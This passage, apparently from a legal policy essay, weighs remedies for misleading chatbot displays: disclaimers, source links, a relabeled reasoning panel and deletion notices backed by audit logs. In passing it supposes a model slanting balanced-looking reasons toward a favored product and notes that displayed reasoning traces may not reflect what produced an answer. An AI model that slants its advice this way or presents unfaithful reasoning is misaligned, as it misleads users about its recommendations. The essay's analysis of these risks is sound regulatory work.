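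These warnings appeared with only some answers. A permanent line beneath every chat, like the one DeepSeek agreed to in Italy, gives users no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. It may still help, however. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment as showing that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective.

Neither experiment tested a warning about displayed reasoning. A warning that the answer may be wrong gives the mattress buyer a reason to check the return policy. From a warning that the list may leave something out, she learns that her brother's remark might have mattered, but she can't look that up. The warning about omissions could correct her belief about the panel without changing what she buys. It would still help the company legally, because a display that no longer conveys a false claim isn't deceptive even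 if people rely on it too much.

### Source links and arguments on both sides

Source links let users check some of the chatbot's claims. In the earlier experiment on obscure factual questions, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had clickable sources and no explanation. A link to each shop's return policy would let the mattress buyer check one of the panel's main points.

More detailed links to sources may not work better than ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that split an AI's answers into separate claims, matched each to evidence in scientific papers, and showed which claims had no support. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with this tool and one with ordinary source citations. Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale when people used the tool, but they did not edit the draft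 more. On a measure where 1 means no changes, their final texts scored 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants also found the tool harder to use and had only about 20 minutes for each task. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It still gives regulators a reason not to judge a remedy by whether it makes users more skeptical, since skeptical people who are short of time may accept the text anyway.

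A chatbot could instead list the reasons for buying each mattress, perhaps noting that the first is cheaper and the second firmer. In the false-trust study, people who saw arguments for both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Under a heading such as "Reasons for each choice", the list would not be a claim about how the model had decided. That is its main legal advantage over the panel, and it would probably also be more useful to someone choosing a mattress. But the model could still slant both sets of reasons toward the brother's favorite, and users could not tell from reading them.

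### A new label for the reasoning panel

The simplest change to the panel would be to replace "Thinking" with a description of what the text is:

> **Summary of text generated before this answer**
> Another model wrote this summary. It may leave out things that affected the answer.

The first line would stay visible when the panel is closed, and the second would appear above the summary when the panel is open. If the company's tests support the warning about omissions, both lines should satisfy the First Amendment limits on compelled disclosure.

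This label removes the implied claim that the answering model wrote the displayed text and, on the strong reading, the claim that the panel gives every important consideration. The company should also have the summarizer write in the third person, because a summary that begins "I compared the return policies" would partly restore the implication that the answering model wrote it.

Even with the label, the company still implies that the summary fairly condenses a longer text. It should check this by comparing the two before it uses the label. Users may also still assume that the listed considerations helped produce the recommendation, although experiments suggest that some steps in a trace do not. The label doesn't affect the answer below the panel either, where the chatbot still says it chose the second mattress because it is firmer and easier to return.

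The company would also need to test whether people understand the new label. In the invented copy test, the "Thinking" panel led a net 28% of people to the strong reading. If the new label cut that figure to 7%, it would remove most of the false impression. If the figure stayed near 28%, the panel's sentences would be creating the false impression, and the company would have to change or remove them.

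### A deletion notice tied to a log

A memory notice can be more precise because the company can check it against a record. The system could delete the note, search the memory store to confirm that it is gone, log the deletion, and only then display the notice. The log entry would contain the time and an identifying number but not the deleted fact, because the log would otherwise preserve what the user wanted erased.

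An auditor could then compare a sample of notices with the log and the memory store. To help the auditor detect later tampering, the company could regularly provide a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The hash would not prove that the original entries were true, so the auditor would still need access to the memory store.

For the note about the buyer's back, the new notice might read:

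> **Saved note deleted: "Has chronic back pain"**
> The chatbot can still use this fact from your past chats. **Find and delete those chats**
> We will erase our remaining copy of the note within 30 days. **View deletion record**

This wording no longer implies that the fact is gone from the chatbot entirely, or that the company has already erased every copy of the note. If the chatbot later recommends an office chair "given your back pain", the buyer will at least know where it could have found the information.

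The notice still includes the claims that the note is gone from the active store and that the remaining copy will be deleted on time. The log can help prove the first claim immediately and the second after 30 days. If a court ordered the company to keep deleted data, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, the company would have to change the last line of the notice while the order applied. The notice also omits whether the company has already trained a model on the conversation, so the company should tell the buyer this on the page for deleting chats, before she confirms.

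The same log could record which saved notes the system gave the model for each answer. That record would support a notice such as "The chatbot had access to this note", but not "This note shaped the answer", because the model may not have used the note.
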